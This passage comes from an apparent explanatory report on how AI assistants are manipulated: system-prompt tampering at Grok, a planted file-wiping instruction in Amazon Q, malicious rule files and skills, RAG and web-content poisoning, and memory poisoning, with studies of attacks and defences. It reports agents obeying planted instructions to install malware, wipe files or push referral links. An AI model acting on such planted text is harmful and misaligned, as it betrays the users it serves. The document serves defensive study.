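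At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), she suggested that someone had meant Grok to give a set response on this topic but had made a mistake that caused the response to come up far too often.

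If Golbeck is right, people noticed the change because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have reached fewer people and looked more like an opinion that came from the model's training. Similarly, buyers at Brackwell would soon question an assistant that recommended one hinge maker in every conversation, but they might not question one that favoured that maker only when rival products were closely matched.

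xAI said that the May change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated company policy and bypassed the existing review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that the company didn't explain how someone had obtained such access or why the change had at first gone unnoticed. The claim that the change was unauthorised also comes from xAI alone. Musk had often made similar statements about South Africa, and if management had ordered the change, it would have been an editorial decision by the operator and not prompt injection. Users would have seen the same answers in both cases.

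IT-Online reported that after the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. An early test came in July 2025, when an update accidentally brought back old instructions and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the responses the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours. By testing variations of the instructions, they traced the behaviour to a few lines that told Grok to be blunt, reflect the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human.

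The July incident was an operator's error, not an intrusion. But it shows how a change to a model's instructions can give more power to people who can write elsewhere in its input. xAI concluded that the instruction to match the tone of a conversation had made Grok prioritize earlier posts in the thread over its own values. For 16 hours, anyone who could post in a thread had more influence over Grok than xAI intended.

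The episode also exposed a weakness in xAI's promise to publish its prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the published history. Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Outsiders can check a published prompt for tampering only if it is the one the model receives.

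### The instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

Also in July 2025, an outsider got code into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI programming assistant for a popular code editor. The code instructed the assistant to erase the user's files and cloud resources. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, attributes this to an access token with broader rights than it should have had. The token allowed the outsider to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

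AWS found that the code had reached customers but changed nothing in their systems because a syntax error prevented it from working. According to the official vulnerability description, which Tenable reproduces, the planted code did run when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the assistant. The model therefore seems never to have received the instruction, which makes this an attempted injection.

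*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that someone who claimed responsibility told 404 Media they could have done much more damage with their access. They said they had made the code defective on purpose, as a warning. The syntax error is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Amazon's checks had let the code through, so either luck or the intruder's restraint protected its customers.

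SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) gives the release date as 17 July and reports more than 964,000 installations. That figure covers all versions of the extension, so it overstates how many people received the compromised one. A code repository records each change, but that didn't prevent the release, and AWS posted its first security notice six days later. The notice described an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification". The updated notice acknowledges that malicious code was distributed with the extension. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would admit what had happened, the company had failed.

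### Rule files, tool descriptions and skills

Operators and users also give agents instructions that other people have written, and these can have nearly as much influence as a system prompt.

Rule files are text files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project, for example which tests to run before finishing. The agent looks for them in the folder where the user starts it. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a planted rule file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidance, but it told the agent to install a malicious software package. The firm says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran and never learned how the file got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

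In Forever Security's tests, similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, and that about half of the firm's customers started coding agents in the Downloads folder. The high rate makes sense, since the agents treat rule files as instructions for the job. Browsers save files to Downloads by default, so the folder contains text from strangers. The file would have been data if the agent had opened it during a task, but its name and location made it an instruction.

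Tool descriptions raise a similar problem. If Brackwell's haulage firm supplies a tool for booking lorries, it also writes the description of what the tool does and when the assistant should call it. The firm has authority over those details but not over the choice of supplier, so an instruction in the description to favour suppliers near the firm's depot would be prompt injection if the assistant obeyed it. The assistant may read the description even in conversations where it never books a lorry. If the firm runs the tool on its own servers, it may also be able to rewrite the description long after Brackwell approved it.

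Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent to do a particular kind of task. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Most of these delivered conventional malware: 335 used fake set-up requirements to install software that steals data from Mac computers.

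A skill called money-radar changed the agent's advice instead. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined it during a study of ClawHub between February and May 2026. The skill offered comparisons of banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled. Every product came with a referral link that would credit the publisher. The skill's instructions required the agent to always use those links, in what looked to the user like expert advice.

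ClawHub had begun screening skills for malware after the first wave of attacks, but money-radar was still available when Unit 42 found it. Malware scanners are poorly suited to detecting a skill that does harm through plain-language instructions about what to recommend. After Unit 42 reported money-radar and four other skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 documented money-radar's instructions to agents, but not how many people followed the advice or lost money.

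Whether money-radar counts as prompt injection depends on what its users had agreed to. By installing the skill, they let its publisher tell the agent how to compare financial products, just as the buyer at Brackwell let Priya direct the assistant. Many comparison websites also earn commissions, but these users had asked which products would suit them and hadn't agreed to let the publisher's income decide the answer. An instruction that served that income at their expense therefore exceeded the publisher's authority. After installation, the publisher could change the advice without changing the instruction, simply by replacing the products on the list.

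## False or slanted content that contains no instructions

If money-radar's publisher left the best products off its list, an agent that compared the rest faithfully would still give bad advice.

In this kind of content manipulation, the model does what the user asked but relies on evidence that someone has altered. Suppose a supplier uploads a forged test report to Brackwell's document store, claiming that its hinge survived 80,000 openings when it actually broke after 30,000. A buyer asks for the most durable hinge in a certain price range, and the assistant compares the reports and recommends that hinge because it has the highest figure. With a genuine report, the assistant would have recommended a different one. *AI Insights* calls the planting of malicious data in a model's information sources RAG poisoning and lists it separately from prompt injection.

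### Why separating instructions from data doesn't help

Even if Brackwell's model could separate instructions from data perfectly, the forged report would still affect its answer. The model would correctly treat the report as data and use it to answer the buyer's question about durability, because durability figures come from test reports. The separation would only stop the assistant from following instructions in the report, and the supplier didn't need to include any.

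Filters that look for commands miss the report because it contains none. Like the email about an approved refund, it would look the same if its claim were true, so only an outside source, such as the testing laboratory's own records, can reveal the forgery. Other filters look for surface features such as odd phrasing, but attackers control those too because they write the text. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points this out and proposes a defence based on agreement between sources.

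### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

A planted passage can't affect an answer unless the software retrieves it. In a typical RAG system, a program called a retriever turns the question Q and each stored passage T into lists of numbers, f(Q) and g(T), and scores the passage by how similar the two lists are:

score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

The software copies the k highest-scoring passages into the context. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for an attacker's passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage must be among those k, and the generation condition is that it must lead the model to the attacker's answer when it is the only passage the model reads.

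In one test, researchers chose wrong answers to 100 factual questions from each of three public collections. For each question, they planted five short passages supporting the wrong answer in the database the model drew on, without being able to read the database or query the model. With a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. The rates were 99% and 91% with two larger databases, the larger of which held 8.8 million passages.

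Both conditions mattered. Passages that met only the retrieval condition filled the context but produced the chosen answer 3% of the time. When the researchers planted the false claims with nothing added to help the retriever, it found 48% of them, and the attack produced the chosen answer 69% of the time.

The set-up favoured the attacker, which helps explain why these results made RAG look almost defenceless. The software retrieved five passages and the researchers had planted five, so on average 96% of what the model read was false. A person given the same passages might well have given the same answer. The size of the database hardly mattered, because the planted passages only had to be among the five retrieved. The attack worked less often when the software retrieved more passages than the researchers had planted.

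*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites several later attacks that need only one planted passage per question.

### Newer models and defended systems

Models have improved a lot since PaLM 2, and agents can now search for more evidence when something looks wrong. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether they do in *Synthetic Web*. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions that a model couldn't answer from memory. In half of the runs, they put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. With that article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

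Several independent articles supported each correct answer, while the false claim typically appeared in only one, and the agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. But they rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. The six models tested, all from OpenAI, are no longer its best, so the exact figures may be out of date. The fictional setting also makes the task harder than many web searches, where a model can use what it already knows to doubt a strange claim. But a model would have much the same difficulty with Brackwell's supplier files, which it has never seen.

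Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that spend a long time gathering sources and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a conclusion they had confirmed was false and generated documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news stories, blogs or posts. The documents contained no instructions to the agent. The researchers tested two open-source agents, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. No report endorsed the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with a single one.

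A document's rank in the search results made little difference. In the open-source agents, the false conclusion appeared in 66.2% of reports when the documents were near the top and 64.5% when they were near the bottom. Timing mattered more. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the document before starting their research, 44.2% when they saw it partway through, and far more often when they saw it just before writing the report. Adding more documents had no consistent effect, which suggests these agents weren't counting how many sources agreed.

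Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each with access to a search engine, all judged it misleading. Those five included the three models that ran the open-source agents, so a model could reject a document when asked to check it and still rely on it while researching something else.

Both studies probably overstate how often an outsider would succeed, because the researchers placed the documents directly among the search results, while a real attacker would also have to get the system to retrieve them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which tested 308 cases of manipulated web content, warns that its success rates are estimates for a controlled environment without live rankings or competition between websites.

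Companies can place a filter between the retriever and the model to catch planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that the results depended heavily on how the researchers built the test passages. Many of these passages shared a telltale feature that a real attacker could leave out. When Kumar and Sahaym removed it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report how many legitimate documents the filter blocked in the configuration its designers would deploy. A high detection rate means little without that figure, because a filter could achieve it by blocking legitimate documents too.

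### An invented champion on the open web

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo couldn't tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to find the page.

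Germain had ordinary write access, and he picked a subject nobody else had written about. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest and failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that his claim had won because other pages had repeated it by then, including his BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, a correction helped the false claim by making it look better supported.

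The companies told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named any champion, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. But these changes may have fixed only the answer about the champion. When the host of the Scientific American interview searched Google for traffic police who hula-hoop, another of Germain's inventions, the overview presented the officers as real.

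Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* had said that overviews are designed to appear where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Germain's experiment shows that quality is hard to judge when there's only one source. In May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI responses to its definition of search spam. Gizmodo noted that the definition hadn't mentioned AI before. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced. The rule gives Google a clear reason to demote such pages, but Google still has to detect them.

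### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was targeting AI models rather than human readers (quoted in Meduza, 2025). This tactic, known as LLM grooming, might work through a model's training data or through the pages a chatbot finds when it searches.

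*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025) found much less repetition. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on its content.

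The 34 answers that cited the network responded to narrow questions. Fourteen answered questions taken from NewsGuard, and 20 answered questions that the researchers had based on obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the citations resulted mainly from data voids (topics on which reliable sources have published little) rather than successful grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

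The low rate in the Harvard study is good evidence that these chatbots weren't routinely repeating Kremlin claims. Five of its 13 questions came from NewsGuard, so easier questions alone are unlikely to explain the gap between its 5% rate and NewsGuard's 33%. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots and classified the answers differently. But 13 questions is a small sample no matter how often the researchers repeat them, and they call their study preliminary.

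The evidence against deliberate manipulation is weaker, because citation counts can show how far a network reaches but not what its owners intended. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question. That might be true if the network had changed what the models learned in training, but a network trying to reach chatbots through search would succeed most easily on obscure topics, where it has little competition. Germain exploited a data void on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create one artificially, and Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate seeding as causes that can operate together.

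A case from 2026 offers clearer evidence of intent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. The researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout found that an advertising firm had built the site, and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. His findings show who was behind the site, but not whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

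### Persuasion, search optimisation and manipulation

Most people who try to influence what others read do nothing wrong. To identify manipulation, it helps to ask whether the content is false, whether the writer conceals something readers need to judge it, and whether the writer was entitled to put it where it appears.

Suppose a cabinetmaker posts an angry review of a hinge that broke within a week. He had fitted it badly, so the review's main claim is wrong. He believes it, signs it and is entitled to post it, so the error is honest, but the review could still mislead Brackwell's assistant as badly as a forgery would. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers to health questions with and without web search, and found that searching mostly made it more likely to endorse risky treatments, often because it had found anecdotal posts by bloggers who may have been sincere.

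A supplier's brochure can mislead using only true statements, for example by describing two durability tests that a hinge passed and omitting the humidity test that it failed. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that accurate documents can also mislead search agents when they answer a slightly different question from the user's. Adding such documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. An assistant asked about humid kitchens might similarly rely on a test done in dry air.

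The brochure is still ordinary persuasion, because everyone knows that a seller wrote it and that sellers choose what to mention. It would become manipulation if the supplier published the same text under an independent reviewer's name. It would also be manipulation if Brackwell had asked for every test result and the supplier had certified the incomplete list as complete.

The forged test report meets all three criteria. The figure is false, the supplier hides who wrote the report, and the supplier had no right to issue results in a laboratory's name. But Brackwell gave the supplier permission to upload documents, so a check on upload rights would not stop the forgery.

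The criteria can give different results for the same case. Germain invented his contest, but he published the story openly on a site he owned. Even if the think tank's reports had all been accurate, the site would still have deceived readers about who was paying for it. If a Brackwell clerk corrected a wrong price in a file that only managers may edit, the assistant's answers would improve, but the change would violate integrity because the clerk had no right to make it. An unauthorized change is therefore a security problem even when it doesn't harm the answers. If the writer was entitled to publish, the content can be called manipulation only on the grounds of deliberate falsehood or concealment.

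Search optimisation means arranging a page so that search engines find it and rank it well. A supplier that puts its hinge dimensions in a clear table makes its page both easier to find and more useful. Google decides which techniques to allow largely by whether they conceal something and what purpose they serve. It prohibits white text on a white background, but allows hidden text meant for blind people's screen readers. It accepts paid links if the publisher labels them. It would probably act against an unsigned article on a business site that links to a shop without disclosing its commercial purpose, but probably not against a signed cooking column with clearly marked affiliate links.

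An AI answer can leave out whose opinion it is repeating, even when the original writer disclosed it. Germain cites a study which found that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, in about 44% of cases it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Someone who reads the company's blog can see whose opinion it is and discount it. If ChatGPT repeats the ranking as its own recommendation, the reader loses that warning.

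### Checking the evidence

One defence is to require agreement between independent sources. Some systems have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. With five passages and a majority vote, two planted passages can't outvote three accurate ones that agree. This limits the influence of any single document and doesn't depend on the model detecting false content. The software also does the comparison, which the agents in Shah and Ozgur's test rarely did properly on their own.

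But three planted passages would win that vote, and copies can look like independent sources. The Pravda network could supply 150 websites repeating one story. To count them correctly, the software has to trace the story to its origin. The method also fails when only one source exists, as with Germain's contest. This is common at Brackwell, where the supplier is often the only party that has tested its hinge. The assistant could then say that it has found no independent evidence, though a buyer may still have to choose.

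Requiring documents to agree can also remove good evidence. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that compares retrieved documents and discards some of those that contradict each other, and it blocked 42% of the legitimate documents. Legitimate documents often disagree. At Brackwell, for example, last year's price list contradicts this year's.

Another option is to give more weight to trustworthy sources, so that a testing laboratory counts for more than a brochure. The weight has to depend on something the author can't write into the document. Zhu and colleagues varied the prestige of the institutions named in their false documents and found that this affected how often agents adopted the conclusions. A forger can put a respected laboratory's name at the top of a page, so the software should check where the file came from. That check can fail if someone takes over a trusted address. Google's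 policy describes people buying a medical charity's expired web address to sell medical products. Heavy weighting also penalises honest newcomers, such as a small hinge maker that nobody has reviewed.

A company can also tell the agent to verify important claims, or have a second agent check the finished report. Zhu and colleagues tried both. Each reduced how often false conclusions got through, but some still did even when the two were combined. The second agent searched the same collection of sources as the first, including the planted document. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence as it enters the research and again when the agent writes its conclusions. This makes sense because their models were good at spotting the false documents when asked directly.

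Citations let people check a chatbot's answer, but Germain says that users rarely click the links and that the cited page sometimes doesn't contain the information. Chatbots also link to bad sources without warning people. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports on tests in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Sites that impersonated retailers or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the site in 57% of the answers that showed one, and warned the shopper away in 9%.

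Even a careful reader can't detect every falsehood by following a link. A Brackwell buyer who opened the forged test report would find the figure the assistant quoted. To discover the forgery, the buyer would have to contact the laboratory.

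## Entries planted in an assistant's memory

Even if Brackwell finds and deletes the forged test report, the false figure may survive in a note the assistant saved when it read the report. Memory poisoning means planting an entry in an assistant's stored memory so that it affects later, unrelated conversations. An attacker can plant the entry with an instruction, which is a form of prompt injection, or with a false statement, which is content manipulation. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), threat analyst David Kasabji says the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

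### What an assistant saves, and when it reads it back

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. It was a list of notes that the model wrote during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws memories from past chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the version released in June 2026 combines material from many conversations and revises it over time, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some of the text used for memory may therefore come from people who have emailed the user.

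The model saves most entries without an explicit request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved for volunteers, mostly in the US and Europe, and found that users had asked for only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found much the same in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where ChatGPT had saved over 95% of entries without an explicit request. Both teams searched the user's message for words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways. Their data predate the June 2026 system, but that system depends even less on explicit requests.

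An entry that nobody asked for can still be accurate, and 84% of those in the first sample came directly from what the user had said. But Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. This is a model error rather than poisoning, because nobody planted the entry, though it could mislead later answers in much the same way.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways outside text can get into an agent's memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to save something. It may follow a standing rule in its system prompt to save whatever looks useful. When its context fills up, it may summarise the conversation and keep the summary. Some agents write up a finished task as a procedure to reuse. An attacker who relies on an explicit request has to include a command, but a claim may get into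 a summary just by looking relevant.

Agents also differ in when they read their memory. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present in every later session, in the part of the context that models are trained to give the highest priority. OpenClaw, the assistant that money-radar was written for, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve an answer, and may also use what it finds to word a web search.

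### Why one entry can have many effects

An attacker has to plant an instruction in an assistant's memory only once, whereas an instruction in an email normally works only when the model reads that email. The user then triggers the planted entry by asking an ordinary question, perhaps weeks later. In Hermes, the damage can also grow, because the agent revises its saved procedures as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. A harmful step may therefore become harder to remove the more often the agent runs it.

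Someone who notices a strange recommendation will probably reread that conversation and find nothing wrong. The web page that the entry came from may have changed since, and the model may have reworded the claim. ChatGPT lists sources under some answers, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped them. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes tracing a bad decision back to the entry that caused it. That would identify the entry, but not who planted it unless the software had kept a record.

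### Companies that try to plant recommendations

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to influence the memories of people's AI assistants for promotional purposes. Over 60 days, they reviewed AI-related links seen in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, not scammers, and one sold security products.

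The companies typically hid these prompts behind a button offering an AI summary of a web page. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added full marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

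If the assistant obeys, this is prompt injection, because the visitor agreed to a summary and not to a lasting preference for the company. The instruction arrives as the user's own message, so training a model to trust users more than web pages doesn't help. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares the practice to search optimisation and expects it to become big business. The motive is similar, but search optimisation changes only what a company publishes, while these buttons are meant to change the assistant's record of what its user wants.

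Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved an entry or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. Its report also includes a hypothetical story about a finance chief whose company commits millions to a cloud provider, given a fictitious name, because a click weeks earlier had planted a recommendation. Microsoft goes on to say "This isn't a thought experiment", but its evidence shows only that companies tried to plant recommendations, not that anyone made such a purchase.

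### Experiments with empty and full memories

The best-known experiment on memory poisoning is MINJA (memory injection attack). *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) tested agents that shop online, look up medical records and answer exam questions. Each agent saved past queries along with its own reasoning, and consulted the most similar ones when a new query arrived. All users shared one memory, and the attacker was an ordinary user who could only send queries. In one medical test, the attacker wanted the agent to fetch the wrong patient's records whenever someone asked about a particular patient. Across all the tests, the attacker got 98.2% of the false records into memory, and the agents did what the attacker wanted on 76.8% of later queries about the targeted subject.

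The shopping and exam agents began with an empty memory, and the medical agent with four genuine records. Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones, none about the targeted subject, so the false records had little competition. In a further test on one set of patient records, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% on another set of medical records and in the shopping task.

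Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent with a single pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent started with just six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to under 7% and zero, respectively. It rose back to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records per query instead of three.

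Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison, but size alone doesn't establish that. The agent seems to have been safer because it had accurate records about the same patient, which competed with the false ones for a place in the context. Even a million entries wouldn't provide this protection on a subject that none of them covers.

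*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), by Torres, Shrestha and Misra, found that a realistic memory gave much less protection. They tested five memory systems, each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every system began with memories of a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events. The attacker had no account and could only send an email or a calendar invitation, such as a message claiming that a colleague's address had changed. Across 16 scenarios, the systems saved about 98% of the planted entries, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did. Attacks worked least often, between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model, against a system that treats memories as examples of past work and not as facts.

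Accurate older entries may have helped less here because some of the planted ones claimed to be updates. When a colleague's address really does change, the assistant should use the new one. The test is also limited because it used only a week of history, while some people have used an assistant for years, and because the researchers wrote each message to match a request the user was likely to make.

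How an agent handles its memory seems to matter a great deal. Dash, Ge and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the attacker's entry in an average of 34% of cases, and a saved entry affected 17% of later tests. For Hermes, which saves more freely and loads everything at the start, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The researchers do not specify in their main text whether the memories began empty.

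In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, planted entries shifted 55 to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than those from users.

### Saved facts and saved instructions

A filter can at least look for commands in an email while a model is reading it, but in memory, commands are harder to distinguish from claims. A note that the user prefers a certain hotel chain is a claim, but it works as an instruction because the assistant is supposed to act on the user's preferences. A note of a colleague's new address contains no command, but it determines where the assistant sends that colleague's next message.

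Once saved, explicit commands still seem to affect an assistant more often than plausible false facts do. In Dash, Ge and colleagues' tests on Hermes, saved entries that began as commands affected 86% of later tests, compared with 42% for false facts. In OpenClaw, the figures were 44% and 6%. But Hermes saved the false facts more often, so its overall gap was narrower, at about 37% against 27%.

Torres and colleagues compared commands to softer messages, which included both false facts and polite requests. A prompt-injection detector that used ChatGPT caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the softer messages. The softer messages were clearly weaker when the attacker wanted the agent to exceed limits its user had set, for example by sending emails without review, because agents tended to treat these messages as optional. For other goals the results were mixed. A saved instruction can therefore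 be better than a false fact at getting an agent to exceed its limits, but a false fact may do just as much harm to a decision that depends on it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to recommend only hotels near railway stations, then buys a car and forgets the request. The assistant keeps suggesting station hotels, and the user can't see why. The preference is out of date, but it isn't memory poisoning, because the user had the right to set it. It would be memory poisoning if a hotel chain had planted the same sentence through a web page, even if the user liked station hotels. The two entries could have the same wording, so neither a person nor a model could tell them apart without knowing who wrote them.

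### Protections for memory

The most direct protection is to ask the user before saving anything. This would suit the summary buttons well, because a visitor who wanted only a summary would see that the assistant was about to save a company as a trusted source. But none of these experiments tested this on real users, and OpenAI's guide to memory describes ways to correct entries but no approval step. If asked often, people might also approve entries without reading them. In Dash, Wu and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT saved about two entries in each conversation that produced any.

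The security company Forcepoint proposes asking users to confirm new entries more selectively, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The software would hold an entry that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it, which should catch a false change of address. This check would miss a false claim about a new subject, because there is no earlier entry to contradict. However, the software would also treat entries about payments, bank details or security contacts as riskier, whatever their source, and an unfamiliar company or contact would raise an entry's risk score.

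A second model can check entries instead. In Torres and colleagues' strictest version, a model scores each proposed entry on its source, its potential for harm and whether it gives instructions, and a further check screens entries when the agent retrieves them. The attack success rate fell below 12% with three of the four models and to 20% with Llama-3.1-8B, while the agents lost little of their usefulness. But the attackers did not know about the defence, and attacks adapted to it might succeed more often.

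Sunil and colleagues had much worse results with trust scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 entries a perfect score, 54 of them poisoned. Well-phrased attacks got through because the model assigned them high confidence.

Source labels would distinguish the forgotten hotel preference from the planted one. Dash, Ge and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from but did not test this. Torres and colleagues used the source as one criterion among several, so its separate effect is unknown. Their scheme gives the user's own statements the highest trust, which would be a mistake with Microsoft's buttons, where a company writes the user's message. The label would have to show that a link had filled in the message. Background summaries are harder to label because a single sentence may draw on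 many conversations.

Making entries expire limits how long a planted one can stay in memory, but it also removes preferences the user still holds. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant an entry just before the victim's query. Sunil and colleagues tried reducing trust in entries as they aged, but their tests showed little about whether this helps. One run saved no entries that could age, and in the other, all the poisoned entries kept trust scores high enough to pass.

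Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This could remove a planted entry, but people rarely ask ChatGPT to save anything, so most genuine entries might look unfamiliar too. It is probably easier to keep doubtful material out by using a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories.

Deleting one entry may not be enough to remove a planted claim. ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that still affect answers, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. The option to stop ChatGPT mentioning something leaves the original source in place. OpenAI therefore tells users to remove unwanted information from saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. If a planted claim came from an email, the user may have to find and delete that email, or disconnect the inbox.

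## Altered business messages and documents

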